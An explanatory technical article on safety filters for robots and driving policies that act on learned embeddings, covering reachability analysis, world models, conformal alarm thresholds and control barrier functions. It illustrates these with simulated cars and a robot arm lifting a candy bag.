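# Defining Risk and Safety Constraints in the Learned Embeddings of Robot and Driving Policies

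## Learned embeddings, safety filters and alarm thresholds

In most robots and self-driving cars that run on neural networks, one network turns the camera image, usually together with other sensor readings, into a much shorter list of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the system works from that list. Robot safety rules, however, have mostly limited physical quantities, such as speed or distance from a wall. Where nobody can write such a rule, researchers have started to define danger as a region of possible embeddings that represent harm. The robot raises an alarm or changes course when its current embedding, or a predicted future one, falls in that region. The methods come largely from control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, with a statistical technique added for setting alarm thresholds.

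### A collision and a spill

Collisions fit the traditional approach well. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, test part of their method on a simulated car that must not hit a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. If x and y are the car's coordinates relative to the obstacle's centre, x² + y² − 0.5² is negative when the car is inside the obstacle and positive when it is outside. A computer that knows the car's position can therefore check the rule with one line of algebra.

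The main example from Nakamura and colleagues is a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. A person can tell from a photograph whether candy has spilled onto the table, but a formula for the spill would need the position of every piece, the shape of the soft bag and how they push on each other, and a camera doesn't measure these directly. Predicting the spill is even harder, because it depends on where the arm grips the bag and how fast it pulls. The same difficulty arises when a robot pours coffee too quickly or pulls down other dishes by yanking a mug from a cupboard. They therefore collect images labeled safe or failed and train a classifier on the images' embeddings to distinguish the two.

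### Encoders and world models

The encoder is the network that produces the embedding, which is also called the latent state. In the simulations of Nakamura and colleagues, the latent state has 544 numbers, compared with 49,152 in a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The latent state replaces the physical state (positions, speeds, how full the cup is), which the robot never fully observes.

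A world model combines an encoder with a transition model, a second network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Engineers can feed each prediction back in with another action to produce an imagined future without new camera images. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) compares such a model to an internal simulator. This is useful for safety work because engineers can repeatedly simulate failures, such as a robot spilling a bag of candy, without causing them.

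Recurrent models are one of two kinds of world model common in this research. They keep a running memory, which they update at every step from the previous memory, latent state and action. An encoder computes the new latent state from this memory and the new image, while a predictor estimates it from the memory alone. During imagination there is no new image, so the model uses the predictor's estimate. *Dream to Control* (2019) describes a recurrent model called the recurrent state space model, which is trained with a decoder that reconstructs the camera image from the latent state. The decoder serves only to provide a training signal. A latent state from which the image can't be reconstructed produces a large error, which training reduces.

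*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains its model without redrawing images. Its encoder is DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that other researchers had already trained, and it stays unchanged. DINOv2 cuts an image into patches and produces one vector per patch. The transition model learns to predict the next image's patch vectors from the recent ones and the robot's actions. Its training error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. Nakamura and colleagues use a recurrent model for their simulations and DINO-WM for the real robot arm.

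The choice of encoder matters for safety because it affects what information the latent state keeps. A small hazard covers few pixels, so a model trained to reconstruct images can leave it out with little increase in error. Zhou and colleagues also worry that features learned through reconstruction may not hold enough information about the task. Their own encoder has a different weakness, because it was trained before anyone had this robot or its hazards in mind, and neither training objective includes safety.

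### States that are already lost

Control theorists begin with the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, such as when the car is inside the obstacle or the candy is on the table. They describe this set with a margin function, l(s), which is negative inside the set and positive outside it. For the obstacle, l(s) can be x² + y² − 0.5², and for the spill, it is the classifier's output.

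A positive margin now does not guarantee safety later. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state where catastrophe is unavoidable. A car speeding toward a wall a metre away has not yet crashed, but neither braking nor steering can save it. The unsafe set consists of all states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. It contains the failure set and is usually larger. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) plots the safe region for a model car on a race track and finds that it shrinks inward from the track's edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

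Finding the unsafe set is the task of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works with a safety value function V. V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will ever meet if it starts in state s and avoids failure as well as it possibly can. It is negative exactly on the unsafe set. When time runs in steps, V satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

where a is an action and f(s, a) is the state that the action leads to. The inner part picks the action with the best future. The outer part compares that future with the present margin and keeps the worse of the two. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adds up rewards over time, so that a long stretch of good driving could outweigh one crash. Under this equation a single bad moment fixes the value, however well everything else goes.

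An example with three states shows how it works. State C is a failure with margin −1, and the robot can't leave it. State B has margin +1, but every action there leads to C. State A has margin +2, and the robot can either stay there or move to B.

| State | Margin | Where the actions lead | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | A or B | 2 |
| B | +1 | C only | −1 |
| C | −1 | C only | −1 |

In C the worst margin is the present one, so V(C) = −1. The equation then gives V(B) = min{1, V(C)} = min{1, −1} = −1 and V(A) = min{2, max{V(A), V(B)}} = min{2, max{2, −1}} = 2. State B has a positive margin, and a photograph of it would show nothing wrong, but it has the same value as the failure state C.

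There is a wrinkle in the line for A, where V(A) appears on both sides. V(A) = 0 would satisfy the equation too. The meaning of V as the lowest future margin settles the matter in favour of 2, and so does the usual procedure, which starts with V equal to the margin and applies the equation over and over. Systems that learn V with a neural network change the equation slightly, to

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

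with a discount factor γ just below 1. Nakamura and colleagues adopt this form because it has only one solution. In the example it leaves A and C as they were and turns V(B) into 1 − 2γ, which is −0.98 when γ is 0.99. The change has a price. Suppose that a long corridor leads to C, that every state in it has margin +1, and that the robot can't turn back. The value n steps before the failure is then 1 − 2γⁿ, and at γ = 0.99 this becomes positive from 69 steps out. A robot 69 steps from certain failure would count as safe, if only barely.

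To apply this to embeddings, researchers replace the state s with the latent state, the formula for the margin with the classifier, and the known dynamics f with the world model's transition model. The equation keeps the same form, but the guarantee is weaker. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution gives an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

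### Filters that override an action

The task policy is the controller that tries to do the job. It may be a neural network trained on demonstrations or a person with a joystick. A runtime monitor watches the task policy and raises an alarm, but does not choose actions. A safety filter can replace or correct the policy's actions.

The simplest safety filter switches between two controllers. Before the robot carries out the task policy's action, the filter predicts the state the action would lead to and looks up its value. If the value is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a fallback policy picks the action with the highest value. In the three-state world, suppose the robot is in A and the task policy proposes moving to B. The predicted value is −1, so the filter blocks the move and the fallback policy keeps the robot in A. A filter that checked only the current state would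 use V(A) = 2, allow the move and detect the danger only once the robot was in B, where no action could help.

In theory the threshold is zero, and a robot that starts outside the unsafe set stays outside it permanently if the values and predictions are correct. Learned values and predictions are only roughly correct. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, accept an action only when the predicted value exceeds a margin close to zero. Switching has the advantage that it does not interfere with the task policy until the last moment, but it is abrupt, and Wang and colleagues warn of jittery and erratic motion when the task policy keeps pushing the robot back toward the boundary.

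A control barrier function allows a smoother correction. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on a chosen safe set, and for every state s in that set some action a must satisfy ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)). Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast the system can approach the boundary of the safe set. With α(h) = h, for example, h may fall by at most 2 per second where it equals 2, by at most 0.1 per second where it equals 0.1, and not at all where it equals zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains the idea as an extension of older conditions to the entire safe set. At each moment the filter selects the action closest to the task policy's own that satisfies the inequality, so its interventions begin early and small. Finding h is difficult because there is no general method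 for constructing one, and the resulting safe set is often smaller than it could be. According to Wang and colleagues, the value function is unique and defines the largest possible safe set, whereas a barrier function is any function that satisfies the inequality.

### Setting the threshold from held-out scores

Any monitor or filter that computes a score needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal calibration, which uses a method known in statistics as conformal prediction, sets this threshold from scores on cases held out of training, so that the probability of one kind of error is bounded.

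Suppose an engineer has 99 held-out runs in which the robot behaved normally, each with one score that is higher for stranger behaviour, and will accept false alarms in 5% of normal runs. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold by sorting K scores from lowest to highest and taking the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the accepted error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new normal run is no different in kind from the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% chance.

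The argument doesn't depend on the network or on the shape of the score distribution, which is much of the method's appeal to people who work with networks they can't analyse. The method also needs little data, although with fewer than 19 runs the rule yields no finite threshold at the 5% level. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected, so the true false-alarm rate for one particular set may be higher or lower. That rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points with 99 runs and 0.7 with 999, calculated from the distribution that Lindemann and colleagues give.

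The held-out runs were normal, so the bound limits false alarms but not missed dangers. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrates a driver warning system on dangerous situations instead, because a needless alert is a nuisance but a missed one can mean a crash. The bound then applies to the share of dangers that pass without a warning. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) does the same for a filter on embeddings. With 99 held-out unsafe actions and a 5% level, its threshold is the fifth smallest of those actions' danger scores, and the filter accepts only actions that score below it. Dangerous examples are hard to collect, and with N of them the lowest miss rate the method can enforce is 1/(N + 1). That is just under 4% for the 25 unsafe quadcopter flights in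 *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025).

An alarm with a valid error bound can still be useless. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) emphasizes that the guarantee holds for any score, even random noise. A noise score calibrated to raise false alarms in 5% of normal runs would also raise an alarm in only 5% of dangerous ones. If it were calibrated to catch 95% of dangerous runs, it would sound in 95% of all runs. Readers therefore need to check which error each conformal result bounds and how large the other error was in the experiment.

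All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but successive moments of one run are not, because each depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole runs. Luo and colleagues use short driving snippets from many different scenes. Any one new snippet is then exchangeable with the old ones, but several new snippets from the same drive may all fail together. This is tolerable for one driver, who will meet very few such situations, but more worrying for a company with a large fleet.

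Many ordinary circumstances break the assumption. Lindemann and colleagues mention calibration in a simulator before use on real roads, and new traffic or weather. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of calibrating on images collected in the morning for a system that will run in the afternoon, when the light has changed and more people are outside. A safety filter can also break the assumption, because its interventions take the robot to states that the unfiltered calibration runs rarely reached. One partial remedy is to reweight the old scores, which restores the guarantee if the engineer knows how much more common each kind of input has become. If the engineer knows only that the change is small, a stricter threshold is enough, but for large changes that threshold can become infinite, so the alarm never sounds. Adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each observed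 error, needs no knowledge of the change but bounds only the long-run average error rate.

### Four ways the world can differ from the training data

"Distribution shift" is any difference between the conditions a model was developed under and those it is used in. It covers several problems that affect different parts of the system, and a method that handles one may not help with another.

The mildest change is in appearance. The table has a new cloth or the sun is lower, but objects move as before and the same events count as harm. The encoder has to map the new image to roughly the same latent state as the old one. A pretrained vision network may help here, and the candy-bag filter of Nakamura and colleagues kept working with bag colours and backgrounds that were absent from its training data.

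The dynamics can change without changing the camera image, for example when the bottle is heavier, the brakes are worn or the floor is wet. If the floor in the three-state world becomes so slippery that the robot slides from A into B whatever it does, the camera image of A and its latent state stay the same. The true value of A drops from 2 to −1, but the filter still uses the old transition model and computes 2. Only comparing predictions with what then happens would reveal the error.

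With an unseen hazard, the training data contain no example of the harm, so the classifier has no label for it and the world model was not trained to predict it. Seo and colleagues show that the model's predictions can still look ordinary in such a case. They trained a world model for a simulated car with two forbidden regions and left out all data of the car entering one of them. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction would approve the drive.

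Their answer depends on separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness. A robot may pull a bag the same way twice and spill candy only once, and no amount of data will change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more of it. A single network's confidence doesn't distinguish the two, but comparing several networks trained separately on the same data can. If four networks all predict a 50% chance of a spill, the outcome looks random. If two are certain of a spill and two are certain of none, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the data were insufficient to predict the outcome. Seo and colleagues argue that a filter that doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty may fail to reject unfamiliar dangers or may become too cautious about ordinary randomness.

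A final problem is that safety-relevant information may be missing from the sensors or from the embedding. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes failures a robot can't observe as they happen from failures it can observe but can't predict. A colour camera doesn't record temperature, so a cooking robot may be unable to tell that a pan is overheating. A spill is visible, but if the camera can't show whether a bottle is full, the robot can't foresee that tipping it will cause one. The information may also be present in the image but lost in the encoder. Mootz and colleagues note that a second encoder reading the same image can recover information the first one dropped, but not information the sensors never recorded.

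Missing information is not necessarily a distribution shift, since the same information can be missing in training, calibration and use. A new appearance, new dynamics or a new hazard can make fresh cases unlike the held-out ones, and the conformal bound then no longer applies. But if the same information is always missing, exchangeability is unaffected, and an alarm threshold calibrated on dangerous cases still limits the share of dangers missed. The drawback is that the filter can block safe actions. If a full bottle and an empty one have the same latent state, a filter that blocks tipping the full one also blocks tipping the empty one.

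## Preventing a spill with a filter that acts on embeddings

Nakamura and colleagues call their system a latent safety filter. Engineers first train a world model on recordings of the robot, and then a classifier to identify latent states that show a failure. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model finds the states that lead to failure whatever the robot does. The training doesn't require demonstrations of how to recover when a spill is about to happen.

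The recordings are sequences of observations and actions, with each moment labeled safe or failed. Nakamura and colleagues mix successful attempts with random movements and unsafe demonstrations, because the world model has to predict the results of careless actions. A model trained only on careful lifts would have no example of candy sliding out of a bag, so its predictions of a rough lift would be unreliable.

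### Training the failure classifier

The failure classifier is a neural network that takes a latent state z and outputs its margin l(z), which should be positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. Training minimises the loss

L = average over safe states of max{0, δ − l(z)} + average over failed states of max{0, δ + l(z)}

where δ is a small positive number. Take δ = 0.1. A safe state with an output of 0.3 adds nothing, because the output is on the right side of zero with room to spare. An output of 0.05 has the right sign but still costs 0.05, and an output of −0.2 costs 0.3. For failed states the signs are reversed. Statisticians call this shape a hinge loss, because the penalty is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line.

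The constant δ rules out a trivial solution. If δ were zero, a classifier that output 0 for every image would have no loss. With δ = 0.1, its loss is 0.2. Averaging the two groups separately also matters because failures are usually rarer than safe moments. In a single average over 990 safe images and 10 failed ones, the failures would carry 1% of the weight, instead of the half they carry with separate averages.

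The loss determines the sign of the margin but not its size. A table with one Skittle on it and a table with fifty may both score −0.1, and a bag about to spill may score as high as one lying flat. The obstacle formula x² + y² − 0.5², by contrast, grows steadily as the car moves away. A margin that is nearly constant among safe states and among failures, with a jump between the two, can be good enough for a filter that checks only whether a value is above a threshold. But *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a margin produces value functions unsuited to smoother corrections.

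Engineers can train the classifier after the world model or together with it. Mootz and colleagues point out that with joint training, the labels also push the encoder to keep the information the classifier needs.

### The reachability equation on latent states

Once there is a margin for every latent state, the safety value function has to satisfy

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action a, and E is the average over the model's possible predictions. Apart from the average, this is the equation from the three-state example with z in place of s.

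The filter uses an average because a recurrent world model returns probabilities for many next states. Suppose a sharp upward pull has a 90% chance of leaving the bag in a state with value 1 and a 10% chance of leaving it in a state with value −1. The average is 0.8, so a filter with a threshold of zero allows the pull, even though one pull in ten leads to a spill that nothing can prevent. A filter based on the worst outcome would score the same pull at −1 and block it. But a learned model usually assigns a small probability to many outcomes, so a robot that refused every action with a possible bad result might never lift the bag.

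Averaging also makes the filter's result depend on the size of the margins. If the good outcome had a value of 5 instead of 1, a pull that led to a spill four times in five would still average 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 and pass the filter. Since the hinge loss fixes only the signs of the values, V can't be interpreted as a probability of failure.

On the real arm, DINO-WM predicts a single next state, so there is nothing to average. Randomness causes a different problem there, because training on squared error pushes a model's predictions toward the mean of the outcomes in its data. If the same pull on the bag sometimes spills the candy and sometimes doesn't, the mean of the two latent states may resemble neither a spilled bag nor an intact one.

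### Learning the values in imagination

Control theorists traditionally compute V on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 points per variable, a car described by two coordinates and a heading needs a million grid points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at about six variables. A latent state of 544 numbers is far beyond that limit, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) had already used this approach to learn safety values for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

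All the trial and error happens in the world model's predictions. The training program picks a moment from the recordings and encodes the observation. The fallback policy, which starts out untrained, proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the classifier gives that state's margin. The program repeats this for a few steps. It then adjusts the value network so that the two sides of the equation agree more closely, and adjusts the fallback policy toward actions with higher values. Finally, it discards the predicted sequence and starts again from another recorded moment.

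The rollouts are short because each prediction feeds into the next, so errors build up. If each imagined step had a 1% chance of predicting something that couldn't really happen, 14% of 15-step rollouts would contain such an error, compared with 87% of 200-step rollouts. Restarting from real observations brings the model back to latent states it has good data on.

Short rollouts can still teach the network about distant dangers, because the value of the last imagined state stands in for everything after it. Once the network gives a low value to states just before a spill, rollouts that end in those states lower the values of earlier ones. This can be slow when each update looks only one step ahead, because information about a failure then moves back one step per update. Errors in the value network spread the same way. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks a random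 number of steps ahead and uses the worst margin along the way. On humanoid robots, this located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than one-step updates did. However, the resulting values describe how safe a given policy is, not how safe the robot could be with the best possible avoidance.

None of this training involves the task policy, so the same filter can work with either a policy trained on demonstrations or a person steering the arm by hand. Nakamura and colleagues used it for both.

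### What the discount factor buys and what it costs

Nakamura and colleagues solve the discounted form of the equation, which Fisac and colleagues had used before them. With the average included, it reads

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

Chen and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends immediately and only the current margin counts.

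The discount gives the equation a unique solution. If two guesses for V differ by at most d in every state, applying the right-hand side of the equation to both gives results that differ by at most γd, because taking a minimum, a maximum or an average never increases the largest difference. Such an operation is called a contraction, and repeating it brings all starting guesses together. Without the discount, the factor is 1 and the guesses need not move closer, which is why both V(A) = 2 and V(A) = 0 satisfied the undiscounted equation in the three-state example.

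Discounting can give a state's value the wrong sign. The true value of B is −1, and its discounted value is 1 − 2γ. At γ = 0.9 this is −0.8, which is still negative. At γ = 0.4 it is +0.2, and a filter with a threshold of zero would let the robot move from A into B, where failure is certain. Engineers use values of γ much closer to 1, but the same error then appears further from the failure. In the long corridor, for example, the value n steps before the end is 1 − 2γⁿ. The table compares how long a corridor the filter can classify correctly with how quickly repeated updates correct a wrong initial guess for V(A).

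| γ | Value of B | First distance at which a doomed corridor state counts as safe | Updates that at least halve the error in V(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 1 step | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 7 steps | 7 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | 69 steps | 69 |
| 0.999 | −0.998 | 693 steps | 693 |

The last two columns match because both depend on when γⁿ falls below one half. A filter that looks ten times as far ahead therefore needs about ten times as many updates to correct the same error. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that training stability and accuracy are coupled in this equation. A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. Their baseline raises it from 0.9 to 0.99.

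The arbitrary size of the classifier's margins also affects which doomed states count as safe. If the corridor states had margin 3 instead of 1, the value would be 3 − 4γⁿ, and at γ = 0.9 a doomed state would count as safe three or more steps before failure, instead of seven or more. The undiscounted equation without averaging doesn't have this problem, because the sign of V depends only on the signs of the margins.

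Solanki and colleagues object that this discount was inserted into the update rule without being derived from a cost for a whole run, and that nothing guarantees convergence to the exact reachability solution once a network approximates V. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the future margins themselves. In discrete steps, their approach amounts to

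V(s) = min{ l(s), γ max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

This is also a contraction, and multiplying a negative number by γ leaves it negative, so B now has the value −γ, which is negative for every γ. But over an unlimited horizon, a safe state such as A gets a value of exactly 0, because its positive margin can be discounted to zero. At γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps from certain failure has a value of about −0.007. The exact solution distinguishes that state from a safe one, but a neural network with small errors might not.

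Discounting can also err on the side of caution. In reach-avoid problems, where the robot must reach a target as well as avoid harm, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that any discount factor below 1 gives a set of acceptable states that is too small. We can see why these problems differ from avoid-only ones by interpreting γ as the chance that a run continues. If the run ends early, a robot that only had to avoid harm has succeeded, but one that still had to reach a target has not.

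### A simulated car with a known answer

The car and its round obstacle make a good first test because the car has only three state variables, so Nakamura and colleagues could compute the exact unsafe set on a grid. They trained a recurrent world model on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering and built the latent filter on top of it. For comparison, they trained a second filter, also by reinforcement learning, with access to the car's true state.

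They first tested both filters as monitors that sort states into safe and unsafe, and measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier produces few false positives and misses few real cases. The image-based filter scored 0.984 in the paper and 0.982 on the project's web page, against 0.987 for the filter given the true state, so using images instead of the true state barely lowered the score.

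Each fallback policy then drove from 250 starting states. The image-based policy kept the car safe from 240 of them and the policy given the true state from 246, for failure rates of 4% and 1.6%. The gap is wider than the F1 scores suggest, though a difference of six drives in 250 could be chance. One possible reason is that F1 counts errors on individual states, while a fallback policy has to choose well at every step, and a single wrong turn close to the obstacle can cause a crash. The policy given the true state failed four times without using images, so some of the error probably comes from learning the values.

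In an ablation (a test that removes one ingredient to see what changes), Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data. The resulting filter was too cautious because the data contained no examples of an escape that the real car could use. Suppose the car's tightest turn has a radius of one metre, and the car is heading toward the obstacle, one metre short of its centre and 40 centimetres to the right of it. Driving straight or turning fully left would hit the obstacle, but turning fully right would clear its edge by about 22 centimetres. To avoid the obstacle by turning left, the car would have had to start turning about 1.4 metres before the centre, so a filter trained without right turns would treat a collision as unavoidable.

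The filter erred towards caution because the missing data showed a way to avoid a collision. The recordings still contained collisions, so the classifier could recognise one. Seo and colleagues found that a filter can become overconfident when the data leave out a hazard.

### Lifting a block without toppling its neighbours

The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a green block without knocking over the red blocks near it. The task policy came from DreamerV3, a later version of the system in *Dream to Control*, and was trained with a penalty for every violation. The arm still violated the constraint in 18 of 50 rollouts (36%) without a filter, compared with 10 of 50 (20%) with the latent safety filter.

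This reduction is sizeable, but it comes from a small sample. If the filter made no difference and the rollouts were independent, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in eight. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the world model, which sometimes mispredicted the consequences of an action, so the value function let an unsafe action through.

They also compared their filter with SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. SQRL trains a network known as a safety critic to estimate the probability of future failure after an action, and it rejects actions whose estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. The critic satisfies

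Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. The estimate concerns what this policy, restricted by the critic, is likely to do. Reachability asks whether any sequence of actions could still avoid the failure. A state from which the policy usually fails but a sharp evasive turn would succeed can therefore have a high risk under SQRL and a positive safety value under reachability.

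Because Q is discounted, the threshold controls both how much risk the robot accepts and how far ahead the filter looks, so an engineer can't set the two separately. If failure is certain after n steps, Q equals γⁿ. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) reports that Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7. At that setting, a certain failure four steps away has a score of 0.24, the same as a 34% chance of failing at the next step. A threshold of 0.3 would block certain failures up to three steps ahead, and a threshold of 0.1 would block them up to six steps ahead.

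Nakamura and colleagues ran SQRL at two thresholds and found that it behaved differently at each. They report that their own filter was the safest of the methods they compared and still let the arm do its task. The racing study also found SQRL sensitive to the threshold in a much simpler system, a point mass that speeds up or slows down along a line. SQRL captured most of the safe states in that system, but how well it classified them depended heavily on the threshold.

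Reachability values have the advantage of a natural threshold at zero. This only partly solves the problem, because a discounted safety value also changes sign at a distance from the failure that depends on γ. But the discount is usually much milder. At γ = 0.99, the value in the corridor example has the correct sign up to 68 steps before the failure, while SQRL's score at γ = 0.7 is already below 0.1 seven steps before it.

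### The candy bag

Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 training trajectories for the real arm, with images from a wrist camera and a front camera. When a person moving the arm by hand pulled too hard on the open bag, the filter could replace the pull with a gentler movement before any candy was visible on the table.

They ran 15 rollouts with each policy, and the filter cut spills by 63.6%. If every rollout counts once, there were 11 spills without the filter and 4 with it, since no other whole numbers up to 15 give this percentage. If the filter had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments, so the evidence that the filter helps is stronger here than in the block task. But 4 spills in 15 lifts is more than one in four, and the experiment covers a single task with one kind of object.

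Nakamura and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to missing information. The cameras don't show where the Skittles lie inside the bag, so the filter can't predict whether a slight tilt will move candy toward the opening. Occasionally it let one or two pieces fall out. A worse failure occurred when the open end of the bag, where a spill begins, was out of view of both cameras. Solving the reachability equation more accurately would not provide the information missing from those images.

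This is why Nakamura and colleagues describe the assurance as best effort, within the robot's representation of the world. The filter is meant to keep the robot away from latent states that the classifier marks as failures, as far as the world model can predict them. It can work as designed and still allow a spill if the classifier marks the spill's latent state as safe, or if the world model wrongly predicts that a rough pull will end well. The value network adds approximation error. The percentages from these experiments don't bound how often the robot will fail elsewhere.

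Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on bags of other colours and against other backgrounds, and it continued to work without further training. They suspect this is due to the pretrained DINOv2 encoder, which is plausible, but confirming it would take a comparison with a different encoder on the same bags. The changes were only visual, so the candy moved much as it had in training. A stiffer or fuller bag would also change how the candy moves, and the world model could then mispredict when it starts to fall, even if the encoder recognised the bag correctly.

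## Smoother corrections and constraints chosen at run time

The candy-bag filter has two practical limitations. It switches abruptly between two controllers, and it enforces a single definition of harm, which engineers fix when they train the classifier. The fallback policy only maximises safety, which it can do by leaving the bag on the table. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues added a switching filter to a policy that spilled candy in 62% of trials. The filter prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials.

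### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Their alternative, LatentCBF, uses the safety value function as a control barrier function. For a robot that acts in steps, the barrier condition limits how far the value may fall in one step. An action a is acceptable in a safe state s if V(f(s, a)) ≥ αV(s), where α is at least 0 and below 1. The best action always passes this test because V(s) is the minimum of l(s) and the value after that action, so taking it can't lower the value.

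LatentCBF works with Q(z, a), the value of taking action a in latent state z and then avoiding failure as well as possible. It looks for the action closest to the task policy's own that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(V(z) − ε)

where ε is a small allowance for learning errors. With V(z) = 0.85, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, an action must have a Q of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.73. With α = 0, it would only need 0.05, which is the switching filter's test. A higher α makes corrections start earlier.

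No formula gives the closest acceptable action, so LatentCBF searches through many candidates. On the real arm it scores 7,600, many of them blends of the task policy's action and the fallback policy's, and picks the closest one that passes. If none passes, the fallback policy acts. The search takes about 10 milliseconds because the network computes Q directly. Predicting each candidate's next latent state with the world model instead took 41 milliseconds for 10 candidates and ran out of memory at 50. *Safety with Agency* had already built a barrier filter on such a Q, learned by trial and error without a model of the system.

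### Values that change too late

Because the candy-bag classifier gives all safe states nearly the same margin, V stays close to 1 wherever escape is still possible and drops to about −1 where it isn't. Until the last moment, every candidate action has almost the same Q and passes the test, so the barrier filter behaves much like a switch. If the margin instead measured distance to an obstacle, V would be the widest clearance the car could still achieve. It would fall gradually as the car approached a collision, and the filter could distinguish a slightly risky turn from a safe one early on.

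Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound that links the two functions. A function's Lipschitz constant is, roughly, its steepest slope. Let L_l and L_V be the constants of the margin and the discounted value function, and let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Then

L_V ≤ L_l · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

provided that γL_f is below 1. If steps never stretch distances, the value function is no steeper than the margin. At γ = 0.995, their setting for the arm, the bound applies only when L_f is below about 1.005. Contact easily breaks this condition, since two nearly identical grips can end with the candy in the bag or on the table. They accept that the assumptions may fail in latent spaces and use the theorem as motivation. It also shows only that a gentle margin is enough for a gentle value function. That a steep margin does harm is an experimental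 finding.

To make the margin smoother, they borrow a training objective from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator. One part of the objective raises the average margin of safe states and lowers that of failed states. Another part, the gradient penalty, penalises slopes that differ from a small target at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. This makes the margin climb steadily from failure to safety. Adding a constant to every margin would change neither part, so they keep the hinge loss, with δ = 0, to put the boundary at zero. Training still uses only the labels "safe" and "failed". In a simulated driving task, the largest change in margin from one moment to the next fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the F1 score rose from 0.981 without the penalty to 0.991 with it.

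The training data for Q also had to change, because when the fallback policy chooses every action in imagination, the data contain few of the ordinary task actions that LatentCBF has to score, such as dragging the bag across the table. Nakamura and colleagues therefore let the task policy act in half of the imagined rollouts. In those rollouts, the training target also uses the task policy's next action, so the learned values partly describe what happens if the task policy continues, not only the best possible avoidance. The filter's training therefore depends on one task policy, whereas the candy-bag filter was trained without any.

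### Results with the car and the candy bag

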